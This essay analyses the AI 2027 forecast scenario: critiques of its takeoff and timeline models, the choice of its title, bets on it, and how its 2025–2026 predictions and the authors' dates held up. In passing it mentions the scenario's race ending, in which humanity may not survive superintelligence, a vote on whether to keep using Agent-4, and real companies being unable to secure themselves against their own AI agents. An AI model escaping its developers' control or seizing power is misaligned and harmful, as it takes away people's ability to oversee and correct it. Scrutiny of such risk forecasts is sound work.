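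### Newman's objection about bottlenecks

The exchange with Newman, a software engineer, was more detailed and changed his mind on one point. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) examines the supplement on takeoff. The supplement first gives median estimates of how long each step would take if people did all the work without AI tools or additional computing power: 3.4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more years to a superintelligent AI researcher, and 95 more to full superintelligence. It then gives estimates of how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone: 5 times for the coder, 25 times for the superhuman researcher, and 250 times for the superintelligent one. At 250 times normal speed, 95 years of work takes less than five months.

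Amdahl's Law, a rule from computer engineering, sets a limit on such speedups. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. When a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole job can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. For a 250-fold speedup, no more than 0.4% of the work can stay at its old speed. Newman pointed out that besides designing and running experiments, AI researchers clean data, design tests, manage long training runs and consult specialists in other fields. He expected at least some of this work to be hard to automate.

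The most detailed reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who is not one of the authors. He argued that the milestone definitions already dealt with the problem. A superhuman AI researcher has to do everything human researchers do, including any task that would otherwise hold the work back, so nobody has reached the milestone if some task still needs a person. Greenblatt thought a shortage of computing power for experiments was a much more serious potential bottleneck, and that Newman had hardly discussed it. The authors endorsed this reply, and Lifland answered some of Newman's questions himself.

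Newman wrote in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on “AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law”*, that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's Law would limit progress after each milestone. But the broader definition gave him a new reason for doubt. If a superhuman AI researcher must be better than people at nearly everything, developers have to build something close to a general superhuman intelligence before they can use it to speed up their work, which could take much longer than he had assumed. Lifland had argued that the skills would transfer between fields, but he admitted that the supplement did not justify this thoroughly "because we didn't get around to it".

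Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, though he allowed that his intuition might be wrong. He could now name two questions that would settle the matter for him: how fast AI improves at messy tasks whose answers are hard to check, and whether better ideas can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

In *Review: AI 2027*, published in Inference Magazine, the reviewer calculated from the scenario's figures that OpenBrain's 200,000 superhuman coders would have only about 25 advanced chips each for experiments. The reviewer thought the company would be short of chips rather than programmers, and guessed that the coders would make research between 20% faster and three times as fast, instead of five times as fast.

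These are the sort of arguments the authors had hoped for. But Newman and the Inference reviewer based theirs on definitions and estimates, most of them in the supplements, and the authors could have published those without the story. The best technical debate didn't depend on the story, though it probably helped by attracting readers, and Wei Dai's question shows that the plot itself can provoke a useful objection.

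### Why a detailed story persuades

Each event a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers often think the added events make the story more likely, because the events explain one another and make the story more coherent.

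The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. In their most famous experiment, they described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

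Another of their experiments is closer to *AI 2027* because it involved professional forecasters. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 analysts about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The second estimate was more than three times as high because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations.

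Imagining an event can also make people expect it. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked participants, just before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They became more likely to predict that the candidate they had imagined would win. In a second experiment, people who had imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team became more likely to predict that it would play in a major bowl game. Carroll's participants knew they were only imagining, so a scenario may affect readers' expectations even if it is labeled "one possible future."

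Carroll's results suggest another explanation for what happened in the scenario workshops. People who spend hours imagining the arrival of superintelligence may come to expect it sooner, whether or not they have found a contradiction in their views. One could test this by asking half the participants to write a detailed future in which AI stalls. If both halves shortened their timelines, that would favour Kokotajlo's explanation. But people who have never imagined rapid progress in AI may underrate it for the same reason, so a vivid story could correct a bias in some readers and create one in others. The laboratory studies can't show which happened here, because they used brief prompts rather than a long scenario with research attached.

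Marcus mentioned the Linda problem in his criticism and then calculated odds for the scenario's "race" ending. He supposed that it needed eight unlikely developments, gave each a 5% chance and treated them as independent, which gives 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

That figure depends almost entirely on numbers Marcus picked for illustration. The developments also aren't independent, since an AI that can do the work of the best programmers makes several of the later steps more likely. If each of ten steps had a 95% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all ten would be about 60%. Marcus also calculated the probability of one exact sequence of events, and any equally detailed forecast would do badly on that test, including one in which nothing dramatic happens. Many events in *AI 2027*, such as Chinese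 spies stealing Agent-2, can drop out without changing its main warning about superintelligence.

His argument is stronger where each step depends on the one before it. If the superhuman coder comes late, so does everything that relies on it. Newman, who was much more sympathetic, had the same worry about the takeoff supplement. He wrote that its estimates formed a chain of educated guesses, so readers should have substantially less confidence in the final result than in any single guess.

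### Charts, models and the authors' reply

Marcus also complained that the authors had written a thriller "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and many citations. He called the supplement on timelines thoughtful but thought it supported a much weaker claim than the story made. The newsletter article *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* calls the effect "mathiness", a word the economist Paul Romer used for mathematics that lends authority to an argument without supporting it.

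Critics had a good example in one of the timeline models, which assumed that AI's abilities would grow faster than exponentially. Peter Johnson, a LessWrong member, found that under this assumption the starting point hardly mattered, and even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The authors admitted building this part in a "quick-and-dirty way". They replied that the growth pattern applied only to recent AI, and that they had relied more on another model, which the problem affected much less. They also promised to make the assumption's influence clearer.

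The Inference reviewer noticed that the story leaves out much of the uncertainty in the supplements. Lifland's 80% confidence interval ran from two weeks to 18 months for the time developers would need to master one of the remaining skills, and from one month to four years for making the AI fast and cheap enough. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Because the authors published their models, Johnson could find the weakness and the reviewer could report the intervals. The charge of false rigour therefore doesn't apply to the project as a whole, though it applies better for someone who reads only the story and sees the neatly changing figures in its margin.

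The authors reply that they never offered the story as a certainty. "The real future will probably be quite different in many ways", Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast. He wrote in a launch note, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the team was "highly uncertain" and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". He also said that people should keep extrapolating trends, estimating probabilities and making bets, and use a concrete story alongside these methods to focus the discussion and test whether their ideas fit together.

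This is a reasonable defence of scenario writing as a method, but it is less convincing as an answer to the worry about persuasion, because persuasion was one of the aims. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that he hoped the scenario would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. A timeline can feel plausible because the writer has given good reasons for it or because he has told the story well, and readers can't easily tell which has moved them. Comparing the two endings doesn't help much. They differ over whether humanity survives, but superintelligence arrives at nearly the same time in both, so readers never have to picture a slower future.

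## Why the title names a year

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered the single most likely for AGI to arrive, the mode of their forecasts. When it came out, their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were all later. Many people took the title for a firm prediction, and some of the authors' allies feared that everyone who warns about AI would lose credibility if 2027 passed without AGI.

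### Mode and median

The two can be far apart. Suppose someone is sure that AGI won't arrive before 2026 and gives these chances for the next four years.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |

The other 44% covers 2030 onwards and the possibility that AGI never comes, and no single year in that period gets as much as 20%. The mode is therefore 2027. The running total first passes 50% in 2029, so 2029 is the median. This forecaster can honestly name 2027 as the best single guess and still think there is a 72% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

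The most likely year in a forecast of AGI is often earlier than the median, because the date can slip by decades but can't be earlier than now. In April 2025, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people predict events, both peaked in 2027 but had medians in 2031.

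In its reply to Yitz, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* uses the three shocks to explain why the authors' own median is later than their mode. There is about a 66% chance that at least one shock happens, but the 34% chance of none is still more than twice the chance of any other exact combination. For example, a market crash with no war over Taiwan and no public unrest has a chance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. The shocks therefore move the median later and leave the mode roughly where it was. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets too, so the shocks aren't independent and 66% is somewhat too high, but the median is still later than the mode.

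Lifland described the same difficulty in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more of these events, though critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

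### How the story kept its date

*AI 2027* places AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the project started in early 2024. He explained this in the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Lifland, who wrote the first draft, had a median of 2038 at the time, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project.

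The team had a full draft by December 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028. He mainly credited an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, though he suspected that earlier events had already shaped his intuitions. The team considered moving the whole story back a year but decided against it because rewriting it would have taken a lot of time and, in Kokotajlo's view, wouldn't have changed any of the implications. He said they would have rewritten it if their modelling had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible.

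Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but that moving the milestones to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

Kokotajlo is mostly right that one year makes little difference to the argument about AI, but it would have made more difference to the politics. In AI 2027, a committee votes in October 2027 on whether to keep using Agent-4. If the scenario had been set a year later, that vote would have fallen a few weeks before an American presidential election.

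By publication, the authors' medians had moved closer together but still differed. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, which OpenBrain has in March 2027 in the scenario, was 2030. Alexander gave no separate figures for himself, Larsen or Dean, and wrote only that the rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

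The authors have described the status of 2027 in different ways. On the website they call it their modal year. Lifland made a slightly weaker claim on AXRP, saying that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or as close to the mode. Alexander suggested at launch that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance that AI would advance at least that quickly. His description isn't on the website's front page, but it is probably the most useful one for readers who aren't used to thinking about modes and medians.

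### The survey that chose the title

Most public information about the choice of title comes from a LessWrong discussion that began with another subject. The original post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. He argued that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had relied on bad timelines. Commenters then discussed timelines that might prove too short, and one brought up *AI 2027*.

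Kokotajlo then looked up a survey the team had used to pick the name. He had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He had liked the first because it echoed "What 2026 Looks Like", the 2021 post whose story he had promised to finish. But by the time of the survey, the team had discussed the name at length, and others had convinced him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. In hindsight, he thought the only better title than *AI 2027* would have been his third choice, which he had used as an unofficial subtitle when he announced the scenario on LessWrong.

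The title "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have removed the date from headlines, but readers could have reasonably complained that it suggested a different work. One commenter pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence looks like, and almost all the rest covers the trends leading up to powerful AI. Another recalled that the survey listed this title beside the web address superintelligence2027.com, so the year would still have appeared in the address.

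### The dispute over credibility

Yudkowsky objected to the title. He accused the team of "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet" and of taking short-term gains at the expense of "more cooperative actors". He had long told people to stop trading timelines like astrological signs. He hadn't complained to the team because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, before it had a title, and would probably have changed the name if he had objected before the launch. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

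He objects that if 2027 ends without AGI, anyone who wants to dismiss a warning about AI can bring up the title, even against researchers who never named a year. Those researchers will then share the embarrassment over a title that brought its authors attention. One participant in the thread was already arguing that if the timelines in *AI 2027* and similar forecasts turned out to be much too short, Ajeya Cotra, whose longer timelines Yudkowsky had attacked, should get credit for having resisted them.

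Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had some influence on how the team made *AI 2027*, took the opposite view. He argued that people who believe timelines are that short should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can treat the problem with appropriate urgency and the forecasters can stand corrected if they turn out to be wrong. Someone from the AI Futures Project agreed with him. The team's side also said in the thread that the scenario was "obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027".

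Those two defences don't fit together well. The authors thought 2027 was only the most likely of many possible years, so a 2027 without AGI would not refute them. In the invented forecast above, it is the expected result. Habryka's argument works for the authors' full probability distributions, which people can score, and for the dated events in the story. It is a weaker defence of the title, because in 2028 the authors could reply that they never said AGI would probably arrive in 2027.

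Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who thought the timelines in AI 2027 were too aggressive, told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the name. If AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still expects it to remain a "normal technology", he wrote, nobody will hold the title against the authors. If it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. His argument is persuasive for those two cases, but it leaves out a case in between, in which AI is clearly transforming some fields, people still disagree about where it is heading, and a missed date gives one side an easy argument.

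Another participant defended the title *AI 2027* as a clear summary of the scenario and doubted that any of the alternatives would have drawn as much attention. That is plausible, though nobody can test it. Others disliked the title for drawing that attention and thought it added to the hype.

In an earlier LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that a year might mislead people even if the authors hedged it properly. Most people, the commenter said, either ignore a 10% chance of disaster because 10% is small or treat it as certain because disaster is serious. A popular scenario would therefore move them from expecting nothing to expecting this particular story, and by 2028 they would either have forgotten it or be using it to dismiss other warnings. The commenter also asked whether the authors had honestly believed the timeline was that short or had wanted to scare people. Kokotajlo answered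 that he had believed it, and that he had since lengthened his timeline by about a year.

### Where the authors put the caveats

When AI 2027 launched, its authors said that 2027 wasn't their median date for AGI. The website's first footnote, attached to the statement that the scenario represented their "best guess", said that their median was "somewhat longer" than the story's date and that the story showed "something like our mode". Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo explained the difference to Roose in an interview for the New York Times.

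Harms didn't think this was enough. Under the heading "Mode ≠ Median", he made much the same point about shocks as the authors did. He predicted that some unlikely event would happen, and that readers who don't understand forecasts would then look back on *AI 2027* and judge it too fast. He wished the authors had made the same prediction more prominently, instead of in places like the first footnote.

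The footnote was vague as well as easy to miss. In the story, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, 27 months after publication. Lifland's median implied a wait of about six years, which the footnote described only as "somewhat longer". A commenter who defended the footnote under Mowshowitz's post then realised that it didn't give Kokotajlo's median either.

*AI 2027* gained a paragraph in its introduction on 22 November 2025, almost eight months after the launch, "to prevent misunderstandings". It says that the authors don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Those two words link to an explanation of right-skewed histograms, which here have a long tail of later dates. The paragraph is in the right place and links to the group's latest forecasts, but it doesn't give the medians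 from April 2025. It probably came too late for most of the 5 million people who visited the site that year, and it didn't help people who knew the scenario only from videos or headlines.

Several newspapers still made this mistake when the group published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, reporting that the authors had pushed back their date for the end of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted a new estimate of the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously with the old date of 2027, though it also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". In its January 2026 post, the AI Futures Project complained that such reports made the change look bigger than it was by comparing an old mode with a new median. But it called this error "tricky", because the group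 hadn't reported its old medians "very prominently".

The caveats in AI 2027 were adequate for a reader who checks footnotes, but not for the much larger audience it was designed to reach. Kokotajlo wrote under Mowshowitz's post that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference between 2027 and 2028. Another commenter there found it very predictable that the public would concentrate on the timeline, and it is hard to disagree when the title names a year. The project was named after its timeline, yet a team member estimated in the same discussion that the timelines model had received only about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team member was surprised that so much of the good criticism was about timelines.

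The team considered changing the name. Kokotajlo told a worried LessWrong reader that renaming the scenario seemed to have very large drawbacks for a change that would only repeat what the team had said from the beginning, though "maybe we just need to suck it up and do it". He preferred to publish several large scenarios with different dates, starting with an "AI 2032" built around Lifland's median. The reader replied that a title should summarize a work as well as possible, because many people will remember only the title.

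## Bets, grades and revised dates

Because *AI 2027* gives dates and figures, outsiders can check its predictions. A forecast of a company's 2025 revenue can be proved wrong by January 2026, which is harder to do with a prediction that AI will change the world soon. The authors were specific on purpose, so that people could judge years later who had been right. On the project's website, they complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and name predictive accuracy as their goal. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when each one was unlikely. One very specific prediction is that in 2027, 4% of respondents will name AI when the polling company Gallup asks Americans about the country's most important problem.

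### Two bets

The AI 2027 team asked sceptics to bet against it. Many made offers, and within a few weeks of publication the team had confirmed two bets, which it described in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Neither bet is due yet.

Diego Basch bet $100 at even money that AI won't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge. Taking the other side makes sense only for someone who thinks AI has a better than 50% chance of reaching the milestone by then. That was true of Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2028, but not of Lifland, whose median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Lifland's figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the supplement behind the story's dates, which also gives medians of 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for the forecasting company FutureSearch.

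Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* will turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The team wins $800 if the new scenario has done as well as the old one by April 2028, and pays Kulveit $100 if it hasn't. At those stakes, the bet is profitable on average for the team if its chance of winning is above 100/900, or about 11%, and for Kulveit if his chance is above about 89%.

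The team member who announced this bet disagreed with Kokotajlo about the odds and wrote that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, that means the team member thought *AI 2027* had less than a one-in-nine chance of matching the older forecast. The judges will come from a list that includes Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AIs of the day. They will have to decide for themselves how to compare the accuracy of two stories about different years.

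The team complained that most of the other offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and that it could bet on this only so many times "before it gets boring". Fifty bets on the same event would also reveal no more about the team's judgment than one, because they would all resolve together. The team asked instead for conditional bets of the form "if there is an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, then X will happen". Such bets could test the story's predictions about spies, politicians and the goals of AIs separately from its dates.

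### titotal's critique of the timeline model

Critics could examine the timeline model straight away because the authors had published its code. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal produced a critique almost as long as the model's documentation.

The simpler of the two versions relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR compares AIs with people on software and research tasks of different lengths. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. This version starts with a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, has it double in 4.5 months, and calculates when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland ten years.

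Lifland gave 45% weight to a variant in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the first *n* take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. This total approaches 45 months as *n* grows but never exceeds it. The AI therefore reaches any time horizon the forecaster requires within 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. At 45 months the time horizon becomes infinite. Johnson's joke about a sloth with an abacus refers to this flaw. For 2030, the formula gives a time horizon with an imaginary part.

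titotal accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation for a few years even if it breaks down later, but wanted evidence for this particular curve. The authors had set the 10% figure without any range of uncertainty, although the result depends heavily on it. One of their arguments even pointed the wrong way. They thought that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and counted this as a reason to expect accelerating growth. But if the delays are shrinking, the released models improve faster than the technology behind them, and the real trend is slower than it looks.

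Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, removed that argument and awarded titotal $500. He admitted that a graph the team had posted on social media didn't show a typical run of the model, and that the write-up hadn't explained clearly enough how much depended on personal judgment. A LessWrong commenter suspected that the team had tuned the model until it supported their intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that the number of adjustable settings was a reason to distrust the forecast.

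He stood by the conclusion. He still found it plausible that each doubling would be easier than the last, since an AI that can handle 100-year tasks probably needs few new skills for 1,000-year ones. Even without that assumption, he said, the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He also called it the least bad timeline model available and challenged others to build a better one. It may be the best, but it can still be too weak to support a date, and the authors had relied on judgment for theirs anyway.

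By the time titotal's critique appeared, Lifland had already moved his median for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 in the time-horizon version of the model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other version. That left a roughly 25–40% chance of it arriving by the end of 2027. titotal thought the revision addressed some of the objections but not most of them. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz treated the exchange as a success, writing that the way to get a thoughtful critique is to post the wrong answer at length and then listen. This approach helped improve the model, though many people who saw the first graph probably never saw the correction.

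### Grading 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, they calculated a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the story. For example, the leading company in *AI 2027* reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, less than three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, and they scored the prediction at 44%.

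Their overall result was 65%. Averaging over categories of predictions gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. It gives the most weight to whichever category contains the most predictions, so their choice to average over categories is defensible, and it also gave the less flattering result.

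Individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that titotal had criticised. The first comparison is a fair test of the model, though the second is a fairer test of what the public was shown.

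According to the AI Futures Project, most of AI 2027's predictions without numbers were on pace. AI 2027 was right that few people would rely on the first AI agents. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, but it struggled to find regular users. AI 2027 was also right that specialised coding agents would do better, though people handed them work through Slack and Teams less than the authors expected.

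An outsider had already made a similar check. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind. That delay means five months of the story took six months in reality, a pace of 83%.

The authors used the multiplier to work out new dates. In the scenario, AI takes all of 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication, to go from fully automated coding to superintelligence. At 65% of the predicted speed, 21 months become about 32 (21/0.65) and 33 become about 51, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and using a newer model that allowed for this, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

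This method is reasonable for predicting when the takeoff starts but much weaker for predicting how long it lasts. Most of the 2025 predictions concern ordinary growth in benchmarks, revenue and data centres. The takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the authors predicted least accurately. The newsletter Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast and noted that it had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the low score came mainly from a change in the starting point. The authors now thought AI had sped up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed when writing the story, but that the speedup had since grown at about the rate they expected. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speedup directly, so the score was an educated guess. The newsletter's writer corrected the article, but a lower starting point still delays every milestone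 if the speedup grows only at the predicted rate.

By July 2026 the authors thought the overall pace was closer to 75%, which would put the takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Part of that rise came from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, because they were old. Old predictions are of little use for judging the current pace, but dropping them means the two results don't measure the same thing.

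A pace of 65% or 75% means *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders, whom *AI 2027* warned about, mostly erred in the same direction as the scenario, expecting slightly too much progress.

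### The story's 2026 and the real one

The authors thought their early 2026 entry, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They considered the mid-2026 entry, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In the story, China's leaders merge the country's AI projects that summer. The authors, who admit that they aren't experts on China, thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The story also has OpenBrain secure itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. By August, the authors doubted that real companies were that secure, since OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't yet secure themselves against their own AI agents. The story was about right on the gap between the US and China. It has China's best models about six months behind, and one index combining many benchmarks showed a gap of around four months.

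AI 2027's financial predictions were close in spring 2026. In comments under the Second Thoughts article, Kokotajlo wrote that the leading companies' revenue had risen above the scenario's prediction. Lifland wrote that valuations were near the $1 trillion predicted for April, so valuation had largely caught up since February, when the authors scored it at 44%.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is harder to check. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, roughly 200 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. In February the authors judged that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had done a run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a year earlier, but they were extremely uncertain because so little is public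 about the computing power companies use for training.

The story's 2027 date depends mainly on how far companies can automate AI research. Anthropic has shared a graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation over time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extended the trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, a few months after the story's date of August. They didn't allow for AI speeding up the research in the meantime, which would make the projected date earlier.

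### How the forecasts moved

Kokotajlo's largest revisions came long before *AI 2027*. His median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, according to the list the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. By the end of 2022 it was 2027. The changes since the launch are smaller but harder to compare, because the group has changed its milestones. Since December 2025 it has forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder.

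| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031, superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

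When the group moved its dates later at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The Irish Examiner reported 2034 as the group's new horizon for superintelligence. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's new date and reported that Lifland's had changed by a similar amount. The table's figures for Lifland come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

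By August the group had stopped relying mainly on time horizons, partly because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. It now preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. For uplift minus one to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. This calculation is easier to follow than the one titotal criticised, but it still depends on estimates. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date. The group admitted that its existing views might have subconsciously biased its choice of inputs.

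The largest change came three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speedup due to AI, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. They estimated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

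All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually every intellectual task would exist before 2028. They estimated the superhuman researcher's arrival in several ways. If research ability kept improving at its recent rate, it would arrive in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from the speedups that staff reported for themselves gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That last figure deserves the least trust, because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just failed, and they couldn't establish why.

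Others thought they had moved too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. People who doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to superintelligence usually think progress in other fields depends on data from those fields, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, approved of the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

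### Which forecast to hold them to

In 2025 the authors moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, explaining why each time. They also published the probability their model had given to the result that surprised them. They have not kept postponing the date whenever it got close, which would have made the forecast impossible to prove wrong. They have been accountable in the way they promised, and few other AI forecasters have made their errors so easy to find.

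Revisions distort the record when people grade only the latest forecast, or when the authors can choose which one counts. In August, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had forecast a superhuman coder for 2030 in *AI 2027*, overriding his model's date of December 2028, because 2030 now looked more accurate. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If that happens, his model's date will have been closer than his own. The fair procedure is to keep every dated forecast and score each one against what happens.

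Under that procedure, the November forecast is the riskiest the group has made. In April 2025 the authors said only that 2027 was the most likely year for a superhuman AI researcher to arrive. They now think it more likely than not that one will arrive that year, so a miss would count against them much more heavily.

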